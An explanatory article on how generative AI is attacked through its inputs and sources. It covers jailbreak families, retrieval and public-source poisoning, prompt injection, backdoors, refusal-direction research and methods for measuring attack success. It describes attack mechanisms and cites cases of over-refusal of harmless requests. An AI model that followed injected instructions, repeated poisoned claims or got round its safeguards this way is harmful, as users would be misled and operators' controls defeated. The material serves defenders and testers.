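# Jailbreaks, poisoned retrieval data and planted misinformation: how generative AI is attacked through its inputs and sources, and how to test and defend it

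## What an answer is made from, and where each attack enters

Generative AI systems produce new text, images or other content in response to a request. The best-known chatbots are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its output depends on its training and on the text it is given, including the question. Anyone who can influence either can change its answers without stealing a password or breaking into a server. A user can write prompts that get around the system's safeguards, which is called a jailbreak. An outsider can insert false or one-sided passages into the documents the system consults. A propagandist or marketer can publish claims on the open web for models to pick up.

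Suppose a city runs a public-information assistant that answers from a web search and from the city's own document store, which holds web pages, council minutes and water-quality reports. A resident asks whether it is worthwhile to fluoridate tap water, which means adjusting its fluoride level to reduce tooth decay. The question is partly factual (how much decay does fluoridation prevent, and at what dose do harms begin?) and partly a matter of judgement about cost and consent. A bad answer could therefore be false, or it could be one-sided even though every sentence in it is true.

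The city is invented, but similar assistants exist. In May 2026, the British government launched its own, GOV.UK Chat, inside the GOV.UK app (Horton, 2026, *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*). Its builders have published a good deal about how it works. Unlike the city's assistant, it draws only on government guidance and does not search the open web, a difference that matters for security.

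### What training puts into the model

A developer first pretrains the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it scraped from public websites, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts that text well. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens for the most efficient use of computing power. No developer has the staff to vet that much text page by page.

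Safety training follows, which aims to make the model helpful and curb harmful output. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model on them. People then compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer uses its scores to reward the first model. This process does not reliably erase what the model learned in pretraining. NIST notes that attackers can target safety training to recover capabilities the developer had tried to suppress.

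The city does none of this work. It rents a finished model, as the GOV.UK team does, and inherits whatever the training data held.

### What the model sees when a question arrives

Each time the resident writes, the city's software combines the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and the new question into a single text for the model. The space available for this text is called the context window. NIST says many weaknesses of LLM applications arise because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. It compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

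Training therefore makes a model likely to follow its system prompt, but nothing enforces the prompt mechanically. *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the British system from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes an instruction to the model to ignore its previous training data. That probably helps, but what the model learned in pretraining is still in its parameters and can still influence an answer.

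Filters check both what goes into the model and what comes out. Filters, safety training and account monitoring together make up the safeguards. In GOV.UK Chat, a simple pattern check first rejects questions that contain an email address, phone number or card number. A language model then sorts the question by intent (a greeting, a request for advice, a question that government guidance can answer) and picks a way of responding, as the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains. One guardrail blocks inappropriate questions before the system generates anything. Another uses a language model to check the finished answer's tone and quality, and whether it gives advice it shouldn't, before the user sees it.

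The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts counted over two pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. This is the operator's own count, and it would leave out any attempt that nobody recognised. According to DSIT's record, outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, found the system resilient overall but pointed out that no one can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

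### Retrieval, step by step

Grounding means giving the model retrieved documents or web pages and having it answer from them. The technical name is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) credits the design to 2020 work by Lewis and colleagues. An operator can update the assistant by updating its documents, without retraining the model, and the answer can link to its sources.

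Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages short enough to compare and quote. GOV.UK Chat splits pages at their headings so that each passage stays coherent. According to DSIT's record of October 2025, its store held about 100,000 pages, filtered from more than 700,000. Those 100,000 pages yielded roughly 700,000 passages.

An embedding model, separate from the LLM, then turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together, so the embedding of a question about whether fluoride in the water is "worth it" should be close to that of a report on the costs and benefits of fluoridation, even if the two texts share almost no words.

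When the question arrives, the same or a compatible model embeds it too, and the retriever compares it with every stored passage. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, give the usual measure, cosine similarity. For a question $q$ and a passage $d$ with embeddings $E(q)$ and $E(d)$:

$$
SS(d)=\frac{E(q)^{\top}E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert_2\,\lVert E(d)\rVert_2}
$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space, so that only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the resident's question is (3, 4), a dental-health report is (4, 3) and a notice about parking permits is (4, −3), all three have length 5. The report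 scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the notice scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

The retriever ranks the passages by score and keeps the best $k$, which is called "top-k retrieval". Wu and Saxena use $k = 5$ in their experiments and describe a small number as common practice. A long retrieved article can exceed 10,000 tokens, while small, locally run models may accept only 4,000 to 32,000 in total. Extra passages also slow the model down and distract it. Many systems adjust the ranking before selecting passages. For example, GOV.UK Chat weights passages by document type and favours current ones.

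Finally, the software pastes the selected passages into the context window above the question, with an instruction to answer from them. A web search gives the model much the same input, except that a search engine picks the pages and anyone may have written them.

The similarity score measures closeness of meaning but not accuracy, so a false passage about fluoride can score as high as an accurate one. With $k = 5$, the sixth-best passage has no influence on the answer, however sound it is, and an attacker needs to win only a handful of places. Checking that the answer follows its sources does not catch the problem, because an answer that faithfully repeats a poisoned passage will pass.

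### Who attacks, and with what access

NIST classifies attackers by what they control. An attacker with query access can ask the system questions. One with resource control can change documents or web pages that the system will read while running. One with training-data control can insert or alter some of the training text.

| Attack | Attacker | Access needed | Who is harmed | How long the effect lasts |
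|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Query access | People on whom the user turns the output; the operator's reputation | The conversation, though the method may work again |
| Poisoning of the document store | Someone who can get text into the store | Resource control | Users who ask about the topic; the operator | Until someone removes the passages |
| Public-source poisoning | A propagandist or marketer with a website | Resource control at search time; training-data control if a developer collects the page | Users of any system that finds the page or trained on it | While searches find the page; in a trained model, potentially as long as the model stays in use |

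In a jailbreak, the user knows what they are asking for. In the city's case, it might be an abusive leaflet about the water company's engineers, written in the voice of the council. Safeguards fail largely because of how safety training works. The damage does not spread inside the system, because the next resident starts with a fresh context window. The method can spread, though. NIST notes that some attacks work across many requests, and that some also work on models other than the one on which the attacker found them.

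When someone poisons the document store, the resident is the victim. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this attacker need not tamper with the model or the prompt that the user sees. Suppose the city's store includes letters sent to public consultations. Someone could submit a letter that falsely claims the water exceeds the legal limit for fluoride (knowledge poisoning), or several accurate letters that dwell on fluoride's risks and never mention its benefits for teeth (bias injection). The attacker in Wu and Saxena's study has no more power than this letter writer. They can add a limited number of passages but cannot alter existing ones, and they do not know which embedding model the system uses.

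Such a passage stays in the store from one session to the next, so every resident who asks about fluoride may get it. An input filter won't catch the attack, because the resident's question is harmless. A store's exposure depends heavily on who can write to it. GOV.UK Chat's index receives a page whenever an editor publishes or updates one, so an outsider would first have to get text past government editors. The consultation letters in the city's store go through no such check. Research on this entry point has focused more on attacks than on defences. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classify, 42 describe attacks that change content before retrieval, while only 4 of 56 defence papers describe defences that act mainly at that stage.

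Public-source poisoning requires even less of the attacker, who need not know that the city's assistant exists. The attacker publishes pages and hopes that AI systems will pick them up, which is called "LLM grooming" when the pages are aimed at models. The assistant may find a page while answering (the search-time path), or a developer's crawler may collect it and a later model learn from it (the training-time path). Some training datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content that developers already use. The city can drop a bad site from its search results within the hour, but it cannot remove a falsehood from a model it rents and can only supply better documents or change models.

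### Prompt injection, backdoors and errors nobody planted

Prompt injection also arrives in documents and web pages, and writers often confuse it with poisoning. It consists of instructions hidden in material a model reads, which the model follows as if they came from the user or operator. An injected page might contain an order to recommend a certain water filter or to stop using the search tool, whereas a poisoned page about fluoride contains a claim that the model repeats as evidence. A rough test is to delete every instruction from the planted text and ask the question again. If the answer is still wrong, the claims in the text are causing the error.

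A planted passage may hold both a claim and a command. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes a trick that falls somewhere between the two, called *False RAG Entry Injection*. The attacker hides a fake document inside an ordinary entry, so that the model mistakes part of one search result for a separate result, possibly with an author and date the attacker chose. The operator cannot delete the fake directly because it has no entry of its own.

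Sources use these terms differently. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls a user's attempt to override the system's instructions direct prompt injection, which includes many jailbreaks, and uses indirect injection for cases where the instructions come from outside material. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) uses "prompt injection" only for the second kind. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. The narrow usage is more helpful to a defender because it separates attacks by the user from attacks by a third party, in which the user is often the victim.

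A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in training and that appears only when a trigger is present. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) groups backdoors with poisoning, and both enter through the training data. But someone spreading a falsehood about fluoride wants it to reach everyone who asks, while a backdoor stays hidden until the trigger appears, so routine tests are likely to miss it. According to NIST, the trigger can be a single phrase that works as a universal jailbreak. An attacker can also release a model that already contains a backdoor, and researchers have found backdoors that survive later fine-tuning or further safety training.

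Many bad answers are not caused by an attack. A model can hallucinate, which the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes as giving a response that contains incorrect information but presents it as fact. Retrieval can also miss the right passage or find one that is out of date. In the GOV.UK pilots, accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the Government Digital Service says that the inaccurate answers often covered only part of the question. About one answer in ten still fell short of the pilots' strict standard, even though the system uses only official guidance. If the city's assistant gives a poor answer about fluoride, an attack is therefore only one possible explanation.

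## Why safeguards give way to jailbreaks

Suppose a user asks the city's assistant for that abusive leaflet about the water company's engineers. If no filter catches the request, the outcome depends on whether the model refuses. Models refuse because safety training made refusals likely for requests of that kind, so researchers trying to explain jailbreaks have studied what safety training changes in a model and what it leaves unchanged.

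### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safeguards fail against jailbreaks and tested them on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Those models are old now, but later work still starts from these two reasons.

A developer trains one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a jailbreak can turn them into competing objectives, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in a very unlikely way.

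To test this, the researchers used 32 harmful requests drawn or adapted from the developers' own safety tests. In one attack, they told the model to open its reply with wording that rarely precedes a refusal, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests. When they asked for a neutral greeting instead, it gave harmful answers to 6%. In another attack, they ruled out the phrases that refusals normally contain. That worked on 25% of the requests, and with the rules reversed it worked on none. Each pair of prompts differs only in the part that should matter if the explanation is right, so these comparisons are better evidence than a list of successful jailbreaks. The numbers are small, though (22% of 32 requests is seven), and dictating the opening did not work on Claude v1.3 at all.

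Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining is far broader than safety training. The model learns abilities, such as reading rare formats, that the safety examples never covered, so it hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests that rely on them. Wei and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in a standard computer encoding that looks like gibberish to a person. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them and Claude v1.3 to 38%, compared with 3% and 0% for the same requests in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read the encoding, so the attack almost never worked on it.

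Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak in the study, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. But it also refused a harmless control question asked through the same kind of role-play, an example of over-refusal, and at least one other method still worked for each of the 32 harmful requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' parameters or training data, so Wei and colleagues could only observe what the models wrote. They call their confirmation of the two causes indirect. Later researchers turned to open models, whose parameters anyone can download and examine.

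### Safety training that stops after a few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat and base versions of two open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. The base versions had been pretrained but had no safety training. The researchers tested the models with 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

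The chat models nearly always began their refusals with the same stock phrases. Llama used one of two in 96% of cases. The researchers then made the base models begin their answers with phrases like these. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a set opening and to 2.1% with the most effective one. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can therefore look safe even if training has changed little more than how its answers begin.

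To find out whether the chat models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues ran both versions through ready-made harmful answers. At each position they measured how much the two versions disagreed about the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}
$$

Here $P(v)$ is the chat model's probability for token $v$, and $Q(v)$ is the base model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the chat model gives 90% to "Sorry" and 10% to "Here", and the base model gives the reverse, the divergence is about 1.76 (with natural logarithms). If the two models give the same probabilities, it is 0. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

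The Llama chat model's rate of harmful responses was close to zero when it wrote the whole answer itself. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate rose to 42%. With 40 tokens, it reached 57%.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train models. People who write sample answers don't write ones that begin by helping with a crime and then break off to refuse. Later in training, developers score the model's own answers. By then, most of its answers to harmful requests begin with a refusal, so training rarely penalizes what the model would write after it had begun to help.

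The shallowness also makes safety training easy to undo. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate for the Llama chat model rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the training changed the opening tokens most. Even ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless set of chat summaries raised Llama's rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, though Gemma's hardly changed. If the city fine-tuned its rented model on council documents, it would need to retest the safeguards.

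To test this explanation, the researchers trained Llama on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The 42% figure fell to 2.8%. An attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. Shallow training seems to explain much of the weakness in this model, but not all of it.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training in today's language models as shallow, and tries to make use of this. In its design, the model writes an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers. The divergence then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision, so safety no longer depends on a stock phrase at the start.

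### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched these activations for signs of refusal in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

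They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$
r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}
$$

The result is a direction in activation space. For example, if the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), $r$ would be (4, 0), which points along the first axis. Erasing this direction from an activation of (6, 3) leaves (0, 3). The researchers computed directions at several layers and token positions and kept the one that controlled refusal best.

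"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies a direction in chat models' internal activations that controls whether they refuse a request. Erasing this direction throughout a model largely stopped it from refusing a test set of 100 harmful instructions. Scores on most tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so the erasure had not simply broken the models. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, asked for the health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous.

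Anyone who holds a model's parameters can make this change, so refusals trained into an open model offer little protection against the person running it. A user of the city's chatbot lacks that access, but a prompt can have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues compared one optimised string that bypassed Qwen 1.8B's refusals with random strings of the same length. Harmful requests still activated the refusal direction strongly when a random string was added, but the optimised string reduced activation to about the level of harmless requests. It also shifted the attention of the parts of the model that contribute most to the direction from the request to the added string. This result comes from one string on one small model, and the researchers say it is not a full explanation.

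Their results also suggest that refusal does not depend on this direction alone. With the direction removed from Llama-2 7B, attacks on a standard benchmark succeeded 22.6% of the time when the model had its usual system prompt and 79.9% when it did not. Qwen 7B showed no such gap.

Two later studies qualify the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, and cones (regions spanned by a few basic directions) in which every direction controls refusal.

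In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B for 11 sets of requests, which ranged from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones, and the choice of direction mostly changed how it refused. Erasing the safety direction removed safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. The original finding therefore holds for controlling refusal, since one adjustment can turn it up or down, even though the underlying mechanism has many parts.

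### What jailbreaks leave visible inside a model

A model may answer a harmful request because it didn't detect the harm, or because it detected the harm but didn't refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to tell these cases apart in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models' activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last of the formatting tokens that the chat software adds after it grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

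To check that harmfulness and refusal were separate signals, the researchers appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer was no. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the models towards yes, while adding the refusal direction still produced a no. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left most of the harmfulness signal in place. Training a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. In cases of over-refusal, the model refused a request even though its activations marked the request as harmless.

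*HARC* (2026) extends this work from the prompt to the reply, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and reports the same structure in five model families. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers. When two directions are nearly at right angles, an input can activate one without the other. *HARC* hypothesizes that this separation explains why certain jailbreaks succeed.

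Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for traces without deciding beforehand what they should represent. They studied eight models:

- the base models GPT-J-6B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B
- versions of those three that developers had trained to follow instructions
- a Llama-3.1-8B from which someone had removed the refusals
- Mamba-2.8B, which has a different architecture

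For each layer, the researchers stacked the activations for many jailbreak and ordinary prompts into a three-dimensional array, with dimensions for the prompts, the position in the text and the activation values. They then used tensor decomposition to break the array down into a small number of recurring patterns. This gave each prompt a short list of scores for how strongly it showed each pattern, and a simple classifier used the scores to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The two groups formed clearly separate clusters, and the patterns were similar across the models.

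The researchers then had the software skip any layer whose scores showed strong signs of a jailbreak. On the Llama model without refusals, this blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left behaviour normal on 94% of ordinary prompts. These figures measure the effect of blocking on one altered model, and a detector's accuracy could be higher or lower. The researchers chose that model to keep existing safeguards from obscuring the effect, so the figures do not show how much the method would add to a model that still refuses.

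For a public service, leaving harmless questions undisturbed (94%) matters as much as stopping jailbreaks (78%). In the GOV.UK Chat pilots, these rates would mean stopping about 400 of the 508 jailbreak attempts and disturbing about 1,500 harmless questions out of roughly 26,000. A classifier may also learn the style or length that a collection of jailbreak prompts has in common, and then miss an attack written differently. These signals also require access to the model's activations, which the city would not normally have if it rents its model through a provider's interface.

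### Families of jailbreak

Users have found a great many jailbreaks, but most belong to a few families.

| Family | What the user does | Cause it mainly exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Changed role or framing | Presents the harmful request as fiction, as a character's part or as a legitimate task | Competing objectives |
| Unusual encoding or language | Puts the request in a form that the model understands but safety training rarely covered | Mismatched generalisation |
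| Long contexts | Surrounds the request with a large amount of other material | Mismatched generalisation |
| Gradual escalation | Approaches the request over several turns, each a small step from the last | Competing objectives, probably helped by shallow safety training |
| Automated search | Has a program generate and test variants until one works | Whatever weakness the search finds, often shallow safety training |

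The evidence for the last column is uneven. Paired tests by Wei and colleagues support the entries for framing and encoding. The same researchers also tried burying a request among many unrelated ones, which worked on 44% of requests to GPT-4 and 47% to Claude v1.3, and they class this as mismatched generalisation. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, gives a further reason for doubt about languages other than English, which is that researchers first demonstrated the refusal direction in English.

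The cause is more of an inference for gradual escalation. By the final turn, the context window holds several cooperative replies, so a refusal would be an unlikely continuation. This resembles the experiments in which Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, but they tested single exchanges, not conversations.

Automated searches for jailbreaks take two main forms. In the first, a program with access to a model's parameters or output probabilities adjusts a string of characters step by step. Qi and colleagues note that such programs usually exploit shallow safety training directly, by getting the model to begin its reply with agreement and then letting it continue. In the second, which requires only the ability to send prompts to the target model, another language model rewrites the request, reads the target's reply and tries again.

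*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts published jailbreaks into seven types by the attacker's technique. Three types dominate: search guided by a model's internal signals, search by another language model, and persuasion or framing devised by people. Most of the attacks surveyed need only query access. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on the two causes from *Jailbroken* and examines which domains of language each stage of training covered. Sorting by cause is more useful when choosing what to fix. For example, training Claude v1.3 against role play did not protect it against attacks that use encodings, because the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

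Many effective jailbreaks belong to more than one family. The strongest single attack that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 combined several simple attacks and succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests, while none of those came close alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the possible explanation that a combination can fall outside the range of safety training even when the model resists each part separately. If so, testing the city's assistant against one technique at a time would overstate its resistance.

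### Models that reason at length or use tools

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In an agent, the model also plans, calls software tools and acts on the results. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers literature up to August 2026 and classifies 116 jailbreaks by the part of such a system they target. It counts a prompt injection as a jailbreak if it gets the system past an explicit safety rule, so some of the attackers are outsiders rather than users.

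Long reasoning can strengthen or weaken a model's safeguards. It gives the model room to assess a request before committing to an answer, which the *ShallowDefend* design relies on, but it also gives an attacker more text to influence. Some attacks lead the model through a long stretch of harmless reasoning, after which it is less likely to refuse. Others split a harmful request into pieces that the model puts together as it works. Mia and colleagues caution that tests of these attacks often cover only particular reasoning models or controlled settings, so it is hard to say how common the weakness is.

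Tools change the kind of harm a jailbreak can cause. An assistant that can only write could produce the leaflet, but if the city's assistant can also send email from a council address, it might send the leaflet to residents before any filter has read its final reply. A harmful task can also consist of several tool calls that each look acceptable alone, so a filter that checks them one by one may miss it.

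A fresh context window protects the next user from earlier sessions, but memory weakens that protection. If the system stores notes for later use, text from one session can influence another. Mia and colleagues describe an attack that plants such a note through questions alone, although it succeeds only if the system later retrieves the note. When agents exchange messages, one compromised agent can also affect the others.

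Mia and colleagues ran nine jailbreaks against Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with various defences in place. They checked the planning, memory and tool use as well as the final reply. A defence could make the final reply safe while the earlier steps remained unsafe. Both models are small, and frontier models may behave differently. But a test that checks only final replies would miss this failure in a model of any size.

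### Can jailbreaks ever be eliminated?

In *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, a survey that also covers models that process images, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that jailbreaking is a "structural hallucination", an unavoidable feature of language models. They adapt an earlier argument that language models will always make errors. In their account, no training set covers everything. Language is ambiguous, so a model will sometimes misjudge what a user intends. No general procedure can rule out in advance that generation will go wrong. They support this with the halting problem (the proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop). A checking step can also make mistakes.

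This argument is weak. It may show that models will always make some factual errors, but jailbreaks are a different problem. A jailbroken answer can be accurate, and a model can refuse to write an abusive leaflet without knowing anything about the engineers. The survey itself distinguishes hallucinations from jailbreaks by their intent and trigger. The halting problem does not settle the matter either, because it concerns programs that might run forever, and a chatbot's reply has a maximum length.

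The conclusion also does not hold for every possible system. A chatbot that refuses everything cannot be jailbroken, and neither can one that only picks from a list of approved replies. The conclusion requires the further assumption that the system stays useful for a wide range of requests it has never seen. The practical difficulty for such a system is the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens, so developers can test only a tiny fraction of them.

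Wei and colleagues argue, more narrowly and more convincingly, that jailbreaks may be inherent in current safety training. The published objective for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4's training built, rewards preferred answers but also penalises the model for moving too far from its pretrained state. Even if developers carry out this training perfectly, it trades safety off against other aims, and a larger model does not remove the trade-off. More capable models also bring new formats and skills that safety training has to cover. The argument depends on the present method, in which developers pretrain a model first and make it safe afterwards, and does not rule out a better one. The researchers suggest that developers might have to bring human values into pretraining itself.

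A defender can accept that some jailbreaks will remain and still reply that it may be enough to make them expensive. Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$
1-(1-0.001)^n
$$

which is about 63% for 1,000 attempts and 2% for 20. An operator who suspends an account after 20 suspicious requests has therefore made a large difference without making the model any harder to fool. Real attackers learn from each refusal and can open new accounts, so the true benefit would be smaller.

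In their survey of jailbreaks, Xu and colleagues find that attacks relying on optimisation or on other language models take a lot of computing power to run at scale, but that attacks which only reword a prompt take less and need only ordinary access to a chatbot. Defenders have to block every route, because an attacker needs only one that works. Someone who finds a route can also publish it, and others can then use it with almost no effort.

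Whether it is enough to make a jailbreak harder depends on what one success would let an attacker do. Someone who wants an abusive leaflet about the water company can write one themselves in ten minutes, so a safeguard that takes an afternoon to beat is probably adequate. The same safeguard would be inadequate for an agent that can change the fluoride dose, because one success could harm everyone who drinks the water.

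## Measuring how well a system resists jailbreaks

An operator who accepts that some jailbreaks will work still needs to know how often, on which requests and after how much effort. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal. The rate depends heavily on the testing method. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried one attack on three small open models. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests under one way of judging the answers and on 2.7% under another.

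### Planning and running a test

Before running any attacks, the tester should decide what counts as harm, what the attacker can do and how to recognise a successful attack. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to change these criteria after seeing the results.

The list of harmful behaviours should reflect what the system could do wrong. For the city's assistant, it might include writing the abusive leaflet, composing a false boil-water notice in the council's voice and, if the assistant can send email, sending either one. Public collections make results easier to compare. HarmBench, released in early 2024, supplies both harmful requests and a judge, and JBB-Behaviors contains 100 malicious goals. Developers may have trained newer models on these public requests. In their survey of jailbreaks, Xu and colleagues ran two checks for this and concluded that such training could not be the only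 reason newer models do better on HarmBench.

The tester should also send every harmful request in plain words, without a jailbreak. Mia and colleagues distinguish safety on plain requests from robustness to jailbreaks, because a model that reliably refuses a plain request may still comply when a jailbreak is added.

The tester should also record what access the attacker has, which may be limited to sending prompts or extend to the model's parameters, and which safeguards are switched on. Testing the whole system shows what a user could get out of it. Comparing that result with a test of the model alone shows how much the system's resistance depends on its filters.

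The attack budget covers the number of attempts per request, the number of turns in each conversation and any other models that help the attacker. Counting attempts is not enough, because attacks differ widely in how many tokens they use. When Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on Llama 3 8B, token use ranged from about 890 to about 444,000 per goal.

The plan also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because an assistant that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Public sets for measuring over-refusal include XSTest and OR-Bench. The city could add its own, such as a question about how much fluoride is poisonous or a request for help with an angry but lawful complaint to the water company.

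Once the plan is in place, the tester starts with fixed attacks, which are prompts prepared in advance. They are easy to repeat on every new version of the system, but they can become less effective over time. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried three well-known prompts that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. These succeeded on none of 100 goals with GPT-4o and on at most one with Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests, repeated up to five times, succeeded on seven goals with GPT-4o and five with Claude Sonnet 4. Developers have probably trained against these personas, so a test that relied on them would make both models look safer than they are.

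In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns how the defence works and designs prompts to beat it. This takes skill and time, and the result depends on who does the attacking, but it is closer to what a determined opponent would do.

### What the success rate counts

Suppose a tester tries each of $n$ requests $K$ times, and let $J_{ik}$ be 1 if the judge counts attempt $k$ on request $i$ as a success and 0 if not. Luo and Han describe two common versions of the attack success rate:

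$$
\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J_{ik}
\qquad
\mathrm{ASR}_{@K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k}J_{ik}
$$

An attack's success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attack works exactly once in ten attempts on every request, the first rate is 10% and the second is 100%. Some researchers also count a request as broken if any of several variants of an attack works, which raises the figure further. To compare attacks more fairly, Luo and Han set a maximum number of queries for each group of similar attacks, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repetitions of each.

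The number of attempts allowed can change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B, using 50 requests. A fictional-scenario attack succeeded on 32% of the requests with one attempt at each, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 attempts. When they allowed both attacks up to five attempts, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. For this second comparison, they also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

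A test on 50 requests is also imprecise. For a measured rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ requests, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$
\hat{p}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}
$$

For 64% of 50 requests, this interval runs from about 51% to 77%. $n$ should be the number of requests, even if the tester tried each one many times, because attempts on the same request tend to have similar results.

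When no attack succeeds, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. A better guide is that the true success rate could be as high as about $3/n$. GOV.UK Chat's guardrails stopped all 508 recorded jailbreak attempts, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% per attempt. This assumes that the attempts were independent and that future attackers resemble the people in the pilots, but experts might succeed much more often.

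Some attacks also give different results each time they run. Xu and colleagues used each of their 13 attacks to generate ten prompts for each of 12 questions, and measured how much the outcomes varied. A standard deviation of 0 means all ten prompts had the same outcome, and 0.5 means half worked. The least consistent attack averaged 0.44 and also had the highest average success rate across models, so a tester who ran it once per question could easily miss a weakness.

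### How judges get it wrong

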